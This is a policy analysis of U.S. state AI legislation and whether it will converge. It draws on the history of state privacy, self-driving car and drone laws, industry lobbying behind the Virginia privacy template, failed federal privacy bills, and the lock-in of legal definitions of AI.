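# State AI Laws and Regulatory Convergence: Evidence from Privacy, Self-Driving Cars and Drones

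## What convergence means and who may regulate what

In the United States, the states and the federal government can each regulate a new technology, and the states often go first. Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011. Several states passed laws on drones in 2013, three years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its general rules for small commercial drones. California passed a general consumer privacy law in 2018, and Congress still has not passed one. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now following the same pattern. States have passed hundreds of laws that touch on it, while Congress has passed no general statute. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) describes the states as "regulators of first resort" for technologies on which Congress is slow to act.

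States that act separately usually produce a patchwork, meaning a set of differing state or local rules on the same activity with no single national rule. How a patchwork develops varies a good deal. In privacy, 23 states now have comprehensive laws, four of them new in 2026, according to the technology trade association CCIA (2026), and there is no general federal law. For self-driving cars, the federal road-safety agency has issued guidance, but states can still set their own rules (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023, *The Future of AI Is in the States*). For drones, the federal government already controlled the airspace, so the FAA sets the rules of flight, and state and local rules survive mostly on matters such as privacy, trespass and police use.

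Convergence means that rules, or companies' conduct under them, become more alike over time. Three older fields, privacy, self-driving cars and drones, provide the best available evidence on whether AI rules will converge. That evidence points in different directions, partly because of who had the legal power to do what in each field.

### Who has the power to make the rules

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, so a state legislature can act without a specific grant of power. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states and the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Congress needs a specific grant, which here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts read that power broadly enough that Congress could almost certainly write national rules for any of the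 four fields if its members agreed on them.

Cities have the least secure authority to regulate. Shipan and Volden (2008) note in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* that states create cities and the Constitution gives cities no sovereignty of their own, so a state can pass a law that disallows a local one. For example, Portland, Oregon, restricts private companies' use of facial recognition in places open to the public (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), but the state legislature could override that ordinance.

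When Congress does legislate, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail. Lawyers call the override preemption, and it takes three forms:

- Express preemption: Congress writes the override into the statute. Federal vehicle safety law, for example, forbids a state to keep its own standard for an aspect of a car's performance once a federal standard covers that aspect, unless the two are identical.
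- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states, even though the statute is silent on the point. The Supreme Court has treated the safety of nuclear plants this way.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state rule obstructs what Congress or a federal agency set out to do. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that faulted Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems.

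All three require an act of Congress or a regulation based on one, so a president's order cannot displace state law by itself. Because Congress has passed no general AI statute, state AI laws have had little federal law to conflict with. Hung objects that the ten-year moratorium the Senate struck from a budget bill in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws and put no federal oversight in their place.

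The commerce clause also limits state laws, even when Congress has not acted. Shipan and Volden trace the clause to the founders' worry about trade barriers between states, and courts infer from it that a state may not burden interstate commerce too heavily. Courts almost always strike down laws that favor local businesses over outsiders, but they usually uphold laws that treat both alike unless the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. State AI laws raise the same issue because they reach developers with headquarters elsewhere, and the pork ruling suggests that this alone does not make them unconstitutional.

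### What exactly becomes alike

*Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016) treats convergence as the degree to which the policies of different states become more alike. This leaves open which part of a policy becomes more alike. Five things can converge, and any of them can do so without the others.

Wording is the text of the law, especially its definitions, which can persist after better ones exist because changing them has become costly (lock-in). Scope is whom and what a law covers, which may depend on a size threshold or an exemption for banks. Duties are what covered companies must do. Enforcement is who can act on a breach and with what penalty. Laws that otherwise match can differ in enforcement, and a duty is much milder for a company if only the attorney general can enforce it than if any customer can sue. Company practice is what firms actually do. Gilardi's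 definition leaves it out because the definition concerns governments, but company practice is what the public experiences.

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne 2026) finds that the three laws share scope, definitions and core duties, but only Illinois requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. The California and Illinois laws are nearly identical in their definitions but differ in how much compliance costs, so how far they appear to have converged depends on which of the two is compared.

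Developers could still close the gap in practice. Dunne thinks many will probably meet the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies extended the European Union's privacy regulation, the GDPR, to customers outside Europe. Californians would then benefit from an audit that California never required. This is an early forecast, since the governor of Illinois signed the law only in July 2026.

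### How one state's law leads to another's

Political scientists have studied the spread of laws among the states, which they call policy diffusion, since at least the 1960s. Gilardi distinguishes diffusion, a process in which one government's choice affects the choices of others, from convergence, which is an outcome. Either can happen without the other. Ten legislatures may pass similar laws in the same year because they are all responding to the same scandal, without copying one another. A legislature may also study its neighbor's law and decide to do the opposite.

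Shipan and Volden distinguish four routes by which policies diffuse and tested this account on the antismoking rules that the 675 largest American cities adopted between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means that officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. Competition means that they consider what they stand to gain or lose, so a city might decide against banning smoking in restaurants if diners can easily drive to the next town. Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it. In the paper's example, a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing somebody else touch it is learning, and one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, adds that officials may copy a state they see as similar to their own whether or not the policy succeeded there. Coercion, the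 last route, is mostly used by higher governments on lower ones, through preemption or conditions on funding.

Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four routes, though the effect of imitation was the most short-lived. Larger cities learned better, worried less about losing business to neighbors and imitated less. Learning tends to spread rules that work, but imitation can leave a government with a rule that does not suit it, so fifty identical laws would be weak evidence that the law is good.

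The routes are harder to tell apart than to define. Gilardi reports on a review of more than 100 diffusion studies in which researchers used geographic closeness about as often to measure learning (10 times) as to measure imitation (11 times). Shipan and Volden could not observe a policy's success directly, so they used how widely it had been adopted across a state as a proxy. They defended this choice by noting that cities seldom repealed antismoking rules and that health research supported the rules. Neither defense works yet for AI laws, because most are less than three years old and Colorado has already cut back the best-known of the early ones. A legislature that copies another state's AI law in 2026 may have learned that such a law can pass, but it is unlikely to have much evidence that the law works.

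Gilardi considers the evidence "overwhelmingly against uniform downward convergence", although competition is often thought to lower standards. A large state can also raise standards elsewhere through what scholars call the California effect, in which a strict rule in a market too big to leave leads other states, and sometimes other countries, to follow.

In AI, several routes to convergence are already operating at once. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Washington once used the same method to raise the drinking age, by threatening states' highway funds. The order also named child safety among the subjects that federal policy should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, then counted 14 new state laws on companion chatbots,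 programs built to act as a friend or partner. Eight came from states where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, so copying is clearly one of the routes. Babwah Brennen thinks the child-safety exemption may have softened the order's chilling effect, but that chatbots would have drawn attention anyway.

Policies can also spread from the states to the federal government. Gilardi cites work showing that members of Congress from a state with a given policy are more likely to sponsor a bill to make it national, though the effect fades at later stages of the legislative process. Privacy fits this pattern rather well. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes three major federal bills, from 2022, 2024 and 2026, none of which has become law. One lawyer Quinlan interviewed blames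 some of the failures on lawmakers from California and other states who did not want to lose their existing privacy laws. If that is right, each new state law makes a national rule look more necessary but also adds to the opposition to it.

### How much state AI law there is

By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, according to Babwah Brennen, whose center at New York University counts data-center laws separately. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121, and by the end of that year 46 states had enacted 159. Both midyear figures were therefore lower in 2026, although California and several other states were still in session. CCIA's December overview (2026), the newest, gives no totals but reports AI bills in nearly every state that held a session. Over a longer period the number of state AI laws has grown steeply, from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024,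 according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues 2026).

Counts of bills vary much more. In March 2026, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported over 800 for the session so far, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracker. That same month, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561. The gap comes from differences in method. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, includes study committees, budget items, facial recognition and even self-driving cars, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, and excludes criminal statutes, election rules and passing mentions. *How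 different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brookings Institution's own tracker. The counts for 2025 also differ widely.

| Count for 2025 | Bills introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 |
| NCSL tracker, from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) | 1,033 | not given here |
| Dawson and colleagues, to June 27 | 260 | 22 |
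| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 |

The choice of number matters politically. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complaining that fifty states are going in fifty directions and citing 1,200 bills. The institute replies that, by an earlier MultiState tally, only 26 of the 136 AI laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. The figure of 26 is a better guide to whether companies face a patchwork of rules, because failed bills and laws that only set up task forces place no requirements on companies.

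### Two families of AI law

Most of the argument about convergence concerns two kinds of law, one of which puts duties on the developers of frontier models. The California and New York laws of 2025 require these developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois has added an audit requirement, and Connecticut has adopted only the protection for whistleblowers.

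The other family of laws covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software whose outputs make or guide decisions about people. These laws put duties on the companies that use it, and often on its developers, when it plays a part in a consequential decision, one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing or health care. Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in 2024. Kohler notes that most of the state privacy laws passed since 2018 already regulated automated decisions or profiling, in terms similar to the GDPR's.

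The two families have since moved in opposite directions. Frontier laws are few and confined to Democratic-led states, but their number is growing and their text is much the same. Broad ADMT laws at first seemed more popular. Dawson and colleagues found bills closely modeled on Colorado's in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland, three of which had died in committee by August 2025. In 2026 Colorado itself scaled its law back, and Babwah Brennen writes of a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Narrower rules have partly replaced them, including at least six new laws in 2026 on health insurers' use of AI, in states as different as Iowa and Washington. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written from startups' perspective, describes the same shift from general frameworks to rules for particular products and uses. Chatbot and deepfake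 laws mostly fall outside both families.

The table compares AI with the three older fields. Privacy has two entries because data breach notification laws spread well before general privacy laws did.

| Field | First state law | Spread | Federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer privacy | California: breach notices 2002, general law 2018 | Breach notices: all 50 states by 2018. General laws: 23 states by November 2026 (CCIA) | Major bills in 2022, 2024 and 2026; none passed (Quinlan) |
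| Self-driving cars | Nevada, 2011 | A majority of states by the end of the 2010s | Detailed agency guidance from 2016; a 2017 bill passed the House but not the Senate |
| Drones | Several states, 2013 | More than 40 states | Congress told the FAA in 2012 to bring drones into the airspace; FAA flight rules in 2016 |
| AI | One law in 2016 (Migineishvili and colleagues); first broad ADMT law, Colorado, 2024 | 46 states passed at least one AI law in 2025 (Babwah Brennen) | Senate struck a moratorium on state laws in July 2025; executive order in December 2025; House discussion draft in June 2026 (Dunne) |

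## Consumer privacy: how states copied one another's laws

California passed the first state law in both waves of American privacy legislation. Its 2002 law required organizations to tell people about thefts of their personal data, and every other state eventually passed a similar law. Its 2018 law gave people rights over the data that companies collect about them. By late 2026, 22 other states had general privacy laws, but none had used California's as its main model, and almost all had adapted a bill that failed in Washington State.

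### Breach notification, 2002 to 2018

California's breach law took effect in July 2003. It covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and its access code. If an unauthorized person acquired this data in unencrypted form, the organization holding it had to notify the people affected.

Other states paid little attention until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold records to identity thieves posing as legitimate businesses. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people any state law required it to tell. Attorneys general elsewhere asked why their residents had heard nothing, and the company eventually notified about 145,000 people nationwide. About twenty states passed notification laws that year. Alabama was the last state to pass one, in March 2018, days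 after South Dakota.

The core of these laws is now the same nearly everywhere, including the three original kinds of data and the exemption for encrypted files. The details still differ after more than twenty years:

- Trigger: California requires notice once an unauthorized person has acquired the data. Florida counts mere access. Most states excuse a company that investigates and concludes that harm is unlikely, which California does not.
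- Deadline: the early laws asked only for notice without unreasonable delay, and many still do. Colorado and Florida allow 30 days, Alabama 45 and Texas 60. California added its own 30-day limit only in January 2026.
- Lawsuits: California lets injured customers sue, but most of the states that copied its duty to notify left enforcement to the attorney general.

This law was easy to copy. It imposed a single duty, which cost a company little until it had a breach, and voters in other states had learned from the ChoicePoint breach that they lacked the same protection. States also had no competing model to copy. Congress considered replacing the state laws with one national rule several times from 2005 onward but never did, so the states converged on their own. They took sixteen years to agree on the core of the law and have never agreed on the rest.

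### The bill that failed and the law that spread

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, cites legal scholars who found that privacy bills in other states soon resembled California's act. But no other state passed such a bill for almost three years.

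Washington State came closest. Its Privacy Act, first introduced in 2019, borrowed its vocabulary from the GDPR, including "controller" for whoever decides why and how to use personal data and "processor" for whoever handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bill failed repeatedly, for the third time in 2021 (The Register, 2022). According to Francis, the main obstacle was disagreement over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue companies that break the law. The state attorney general's office wanted one, but the technology companies did not.

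Virginia passed a law based on the Washington pattern in early 2021, about six weeks after the bill was introduced. Colorado did the same that year, and Utah and Connecticut in 2022. Seven more states passed such laws in 2023 and another seven in 2024, according to *US State Privacy Laws Overview* by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. None did in 2025. At the end of that year, Francis wondered whether the states most likely to act had already done so, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont all passed laws in the first half of 2026. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), the four laws largely follow what it calls the consensus framework. Lists that count 24 states, such as Byte Back's (2026), include Florida, where most of the law applies only to certain companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

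The laws in this family share a structure. Consumers can see, correct, delete and download their data. They can opt out of targeted advertising, of the sale of their data, and of profiling used in decisions that have major effects on them. Companies need consent before they use sensitive data. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in eight states, including Virginia and Texas, the attorney general must always give a company the chance to fix a violation before suing.

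The table draws mostly on Francis's comparison. It includes Maryland's 2024 law, which departs furthest from Virginia's.

| Provision | California | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a "sale" of data | Exchange for money or anything else of value | Exchange for money only | Exchange for money or anything else of value |
| What counts as "sensitive data" | Race, health, precise location and similar traits, plus Social Security numbers, account log-ins, message contents and neural data | Race, religion, health diagnosis, sexual orientation, immigration status, genetic and biometric identifiers, children's data, precise location | Similar to Virginia's list, with broader health data and transgender or nonbinary status |
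| Rule for sensitive data | Consumers can tell a company to limit its use | Company needs consent first | Only where strictly necessary for a product the consumer requested; no sale |
| Limit on collecting other data | What a consumer would reasonably expect, a compatible purpose, or consent | What is reasonably necessary for the purposes the company discloses | What is reasonably necessary for a product the consumer requested |
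| Enforcement | Attorney general and a separate privacy agency | Attorney general, after a 30-day chance to fix the violation | Attorney general |
| Private lawsuits | Only over data breaches | None | None under this law |

The strength of the opt-out right depends on how a state defines "sale." Companies often give customer data to advertising partners in exchange for services or access to other firms' customers, rather than cash. In 2024, California treated such an exchange by the delivery company DoorDash as a sale. Virginia's definition would not cover it, so consumers there could not use their right to opt out of sales to stop it.

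California's law is stricter in most rows of the table, but not on sensitive data, where Virginia requires consent and California only lets consumers object. California's law is the only one that covers employees' data. Any ranking of the laws depends on how much weight each provision gets. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), from two advocacy groups that favor strict limits on collection and private lawsuits, gave California a B+, Maryland a B-, and Virginia and eight other states an F.

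### Why the copies followed Virginia

Francis attributes much of California's failure as a model to its instability. Voters rewrote the law through a second ballot initiative in 2020, and two regulators have issued rules under it since. A legislature that copied it in 2021 would have copied an unfinished law. The Washington bill was shorter, and several years of drafting had improved it. Francis mentions lobbying as another possible factor, but only in a footnote. The Future of Privacy Forum, which published the analysis, counts Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its members, and one of its staff gave expert testimony at a Virginia hearing on the 2021 bill.

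*Back to the Future, Part II*, by the law firm Constangy, offers a different explanation, that other states thought California's law was too close to the GDPR and too hard on business. This can be only partly right, because the Washington bill took more of its vocabulary from the GDPR than California's law did, though it left out the GDPR's most demanding requirement, that a company have a legal basis for every use of personal data.

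Critics of the industry see lobbying as the main reason state privacy laws are similar. *Laboratories of Capture*, by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the advocacy group Issue One, traces the bills through lobbying disclosures and hearing recordings. Amazon spent $2.3 million on lobbying in Washington State in 2019, more than six times its 2018 total, and a Microsoft policy director marked up the draft bill. In Virginia, a lobbyist working for Amazon wrote the bill and gave it to its sponsor, Senator David Marsden. The Reuters reporters Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra had described Amazon's role earlier, in 2021, using confidential company documents. They found that its political donations in Virginia had grown tenfold over four years.

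In 2020, Connecticut's Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, introduced a privacy bill that let consumers sue. He told The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology companies, that lobbyists hired to defeat the bill had filled the hearing room. That bill and a revised one in 2021 failed. The version that passed in 2022 did not let consumers sue, and its sponsor acknowledged negotiating the language with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group whose members include Amazon and Meta. Kingman then promoted Connecticut's law in other states as a consumer-friendly model. Consumer Reports had supported the law, but only to head off a weaker one.

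The Next Web (2022) reports that another lobbyist for the same coalition helped the sponsor of Utah's 2022 bill present substitute language. Five large technology companies had 23 registered lobbyists in the state over two sessions, 13 of them new there. Alaska's legislature considered a bill with stronger enforcement than Virginia's. It heard from four industry groups opposed to the bill, then gave most of a committee meeting to a Microsoft presentation, and the bill went no further.

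Some of the copying extended to exact numbers. Virginia's law applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, and Francis notes that most of the states that came next used the same number. That is about 1 percent of Virginians but about 3 percent of Iowans, so the same threshold exempts more companies in a small state. Many laws also define precise location as a radius of 1,750 feet. This looks more like imitation than learning, because a legislature that had studied how many companies it wanted to cover would probably have scaled the threshold to its population, as Montana and Delaware later tried to do.

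Senator Whitney Westerfield of Kentucky sponsored a stronger bill, but his state passed it over. He testified to Vermont legislators in 2024 that everyone had told him to follow Virginia and that "no one could explain why Virginia was the model."

### Departures from the template

Colorado and Connecticut added two ideas from California to the Virginia model: the broad definition of a sale and a browser signal that opts a person out of sales on every site. Twelve states now require companies to honor such signals. Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?* quotes Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who thinks most states are ending up somewhere between California and Virginia.

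Exemptions have narrowed too. Eight of the first ten laws exempted any organization subject to federal health privacy law, but six of the next nine exempted only the health data itself. Exemptions for financial companies began to narrow in the same way, partly because car dealers that offered loans were claiming that their whole business was exempt.

Maryland went further than most states, which let a company collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes listed in its privacy notice, so a company can collect more by listing more purposes. Maryland ties collection to the product the customer asked for, bans the sale of sensitive data and bans targeted advertising to anyone the company should know is under 18. Nobody yet knows how much effect the collection rule will have, since a company might argue that selling data is necessary to provide its service. The Massachusetts Senate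 passed a similar bill 40 to 0 in September 2025, but the state is not among the 23 with a privacy law.

Connecticut has revised its law several times. The latest major changes to take effect were passed in 2025 and came into force in July 2026. They cut the threshold to 35,000 residents and extend the law to nearly any company that handles sensitive data. They also add financial and neural data to the sensitive category and ban targeted advertising to minors. People can now opt out of profiling used in any automated decision with major effects. Previously, they could do so only when software alone made the decision. Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz (2026), in *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities*, report that Connecticut, Maryland and Virginia all passed further significant amendments in 2026.

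Amendments can make the laws more alike. In 2025 Utah added the right to correct data, which nearly every comparable state already had. But new rights tend to start in one state and change as others adopt them, which makes the laws less alike. Oregon's 2023 law lets people learn which specific companies received personal data. Delaware's gives only categories of recipients, but they are specific to the person who asks. Maryland's version is weaker than Delaware's, and Minnesota's follows Oregon's. The laws' basic structure has barely changed, but a company that complied fully with Virginia's law in 2023 would now violate several others.

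### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, ten years before California's general privacy law. A company must get written consent before it collects fingerprints, face scans or similar identifiers, must publish a schedule for deleting them, and may not sell them. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a plaintiff did not have to show any further harm, and class actions multiplied. Facebook settled one for $650 million. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, however many times a company scanned them.

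Other states adopted duties like those in Illinois's biometric privacy law but did not let individuals sue to enforce them. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington passed one in 2017, both enforceable only by the attorney general. Colorado added biometric rules influenced by Illinois's to its privacy law in 2024 and extended them to employers, again without a private right of action. Washington did allow private suits in its 2023 law on consumer health data, but Nevada left them out of the similar law it adopted that year.

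Each state that leaves private lawsuits out of its privacy law makes it harder for the next state to include them. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a general privacy bill with a limited private right of action. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, objecting that the provision would make the state "a national outlier," according to LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*.

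### The federal bills

Congress came closest to a national privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited what companies could collect, banned discriminatory uses of data and let individuals sue. In return, it would have overridden most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it 53 to 2.

California was the main obstacle to the bill. The bill preserved Illinois's biometric law and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, and the committee's version would have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. The agency opposed it anyway, as did the governor and the attorney general. They wanted federal minimum standards that states could exceed, but the bill generally barred states from going further. California's 2020 initiative allows the legislature to amend the privacy law only in ways that further its purpose, whereas Congress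 could weaken a federal law at any time. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, announced that September that the bill did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and the bill never reached a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, considered its enforcement provisions too weak.

Cantwell then negotiated the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. The new bill kept much of the earlier one. A revised draft dropped the civil rights provisions, the groups that had fought for them withdrew their support, and the House committee canceled its vote in June. California again objected to the override. Zeng and colleagues argue that industry lobbying sharpened the disagreements over enforcement and preemption in both years.

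The 2026 bill is a Republican proposal called the SECURE Data Act, which had a House subcommittee hearing in June. Its supporters cite the state laws as evidence. Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes the president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce telling the subcommittee that "the model is proven." In 2022 the Utah lobbyist said he hoped Utah's approach would eventually become federal law. Critics say the bill would weaken the stronger state laws. Opposition now extends beyond California. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office objects to the ceiling, although Hawaii has no general privacy law. The office wants the legislature to stay free to respond to new technologies. Congress has not passed the bill.

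### Did the market or the industry choose the template?

Trade groups attribute the similarity of state laws to the cost of complying with different ones. The Record quotes NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, as saying that small businesses struggle to comply with many conflicting laws. In January 2024 another trade group, TechNet, told a Minnesota legislator that 12 states had already borrowed from the Virginia and Connecticut framework, and that each new concept or definition could raise costs. Critics such as EPIC reply that the companies complaining about differences wrote the text that the state laws share.

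The cost argument is sound, and it becomes stronger with each state that adopts the template, but it cannot explain why the template was Virginia's. In early 2021 California had the only law of this kind, and companies with customers there were already complying with it. If legislators and lobbyists had mainly wanted to avoid a second set of rules, they would have copied California. The companies instead backed Virginia's text, which Microsoft and Amazon had helped to write, and which had a narrower definition of sale and created no new agency. Legislators had an independent reason to look elsewhere, because California's law was unstable, but Virginia's text was the available alternative.

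Most plausibly, industry had the greatest influence on the first choice, and the convenience of uniformity then made that choice hard to reverse. This lock-in did not require Virginia's law to be the best one. Much of the evidence comes from advocacy groups, and lobbying records show who had access, not what legislators would have done without lobbying. Some Republican-led states would probably have passed a light law anyway. The industry also loses sometimes. Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's law, testified that the State Privacy and Security Coalition had sent her a markup turning her bill into a copy of Virginia's or Delaware's, but Maryland passed the stricter version.

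### What carries over to AI

State AI laws come from many of the same legislatures and face many of the same lobbyists as the privacy laws. The disputes over whether individuals can sue and whether federal law should limit state protections have already reappeared, and weak enforcement may too. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told Tech Brew that attorneys general lack the resources to enforce the privacy laws, and that big companies treat the small risk of a case as a cost of doing business. Two states with identical AI laws could therefore protect people very differently if one attorney general's office has a larger budget.

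The privacy laws also govern some AI directly, through the right to opt out of profiling. In 2024, Minnesota added the right to question the result, learn the reason for it and have a decision based on wrong data reconsidered. Connecticut copied this but limited reconsideration to housing decisions. These rights cover decisions about employment, but outside California the laws exclude employees' data, so it is unclear how much they help people rejected by hiring software.

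Privacy is a poorer guide to which AI law other states will copy. In 2025 Constangy expected other states to use Colorado's AI act as a reference, as they had used the first privacy laws, and legislators elsewhere did borrow from it. Most of those bills failed, and Colorado has since cut the act back. In hindsight, Colorado resembles California in 2018 more than Virginia in 2021. Like California, it drew legislators' attention to the subject with a law that industry opposed and that soon changed. If the parallel holds, the AI law that spreads will be a later, less strict one that companies can accept.

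Privacy and AI laws also differ in subject matter. Constangy points out that privacy laws settled on shared principles such as notice, consent and security, while AI bills differ even on which systems to cover. Some address software that makes high-risk decisions, some only generative AI, and others all AI. Privacy legislators could also borrow the GDPR's vocabulary, whereas few governments have copied the European Union's AI Act. The cost argument for uniformity also depends on whom a law covers. General privacy laws reach shops, banks and app makers in every state, as broad laws on automated decisions would, so many businesses have reason to object to fifty versions. Frontier laws apply to a handful of very large developers, which can more easily afford to track several statutes but can also more easily send someone to help write them.

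## How definitions of AI pass from one law to the next

Each state that adopted Virginia's privacy law made it harder for the next state to choose something else. Definitions spread in a similar way, often without the rest of the law. A legislator with an entirely new idea for regulating AI still has to define AI, and the quickest way is to copy the wording of an existing law.

### How a definition gets locked in

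The theory of lock-in comes from economic history. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the standard keyboard layout survived because typists had learned it, employers bought machines to suit them, and new typists then learned it too. W. Brian Arthur modeled the process mathematically in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Their tastes differ, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If chance gives one a large enough early lead, buyers who would have preferred its rival also choose the leader, and the rival never recovers, even if it is the better technology.

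Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a keyboard better than QWERTY was poor. A legal definition may likewise last for decades because it is good enough. It is locked in only if a better definition is available and the expense or effort of switching keeps people from using it.

Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. A better product can win customers one at a time, but a better law needs a majority, and the people who have adapted to the old law will lobby to keep it. For a legal definition, the process runs roughly as follows:

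1. Drafters reuse text. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the Aspen Institute's technology program, draw on interviews with legislative staff. They found the same wording in laws with very different goals, and little record of the assumptions behind it.
2. Companies build on the text. They write contracts, product inventories and staff training around the defined term.
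3. Courts interpret it. A ruling makes the wording more predictable and therefore more attractive to copy. Courts usually presume that a legislature borrowing another state's words also accepts how that state's courts have read them.
4. Change becomes costly. A new definition unsettles the contracts and the rulings, and often the rest of the statute too. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, mapped the 60 defined terms in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. The word "individual" appeared in the definitions of 36 others, so rewriting it would have changed all of them.

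The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 has been through all four steps. It defines a "consumer report" as certain information from a "consumer reporting agency," and such an agency as a business that assembles information to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have used this circularity to argue that they are not consumer reporting agencies and that their data are not consumer reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acknowledged the problem and proposed a fix in December 2024, but withdrew the proposal the next year.

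Most AI definitions have only reached the second step. When the Aspen handbook came out in March 2026, no Colorado court had interpreted the definition in the state's AI act, and courts had barely addressed the 2018 federal definition. Legislatures can therefore still change their AI definitions fairly easily, though each new law that copies a definition makes this harder.

### Four families of definition

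Adams and colleagues trace nearly every legal definition of AI in American law and legislation to one of four sources.

| Family | Source text | Original purpose | Related text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | The US defense authorization act of 2018 | Organizing and funding military AI | A 2022 federal law and a 2025 White House memo on agencies' use of AI |
| OECD | A 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization | A shared international vocabulary | A 2020 federal law, the EU AI Act, Colorado's 2024 act |
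| Automated decision system | The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal bill that never passed | Making companies assess how their software affects consumers | Bills in Washington State and Connecticut, California's 2025 privacy rules |
| General-purpose AI | The EU AI Act of 2024 | Duties for makers of models with many uses | The 2023 federal executive order on AI, California's 2025 frontier law |

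A borderline case shows the differences most clearly. Suppose a staffing firm scores résumés with a formula that gives two points for each year of experience, five for a degree, and one for each word that matches the job advertisement. A manager chose the weights by hand, and the software learns nothing. A recruiter reads the twenty highest-scoring résumés, and nobody reads the rest.

A system counts as AI under the defense definition if it meets any one of five descriptions. The formula doesn't meet most of them, since it neither learns nor acts like a human. But the fourth covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task." Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on this definition, thinks this is vague enough to include rule-based software, so the formula is arguably AI. The broad definition was useful to a department that wanted to track and fund anything resembling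 AI, but it is much less suitable for a law with penalties.

Whether the OECD family of definitions covers a formula that ranks applicants depends on the version. The 2019 text covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. It includes the formula because a ranking of applicants is a recommendation. Congress copied this wording in 2020 but added that the system must use automated analysis to turn what it perceives into models. The formula doesn't do this, so Congress's definition probably excludes it.

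The OECD rewrote its definition of AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and Colorado adopted nearly the same words in 2024. Both definitions require a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Even contributors to the handbook disagree about whether a fixed formula infers anything. Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher, writes that rule-based systems cannot be said to infer. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the entry on Colorado, reads the state's version as covering them. The EU AI Act uses similar wording, but its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

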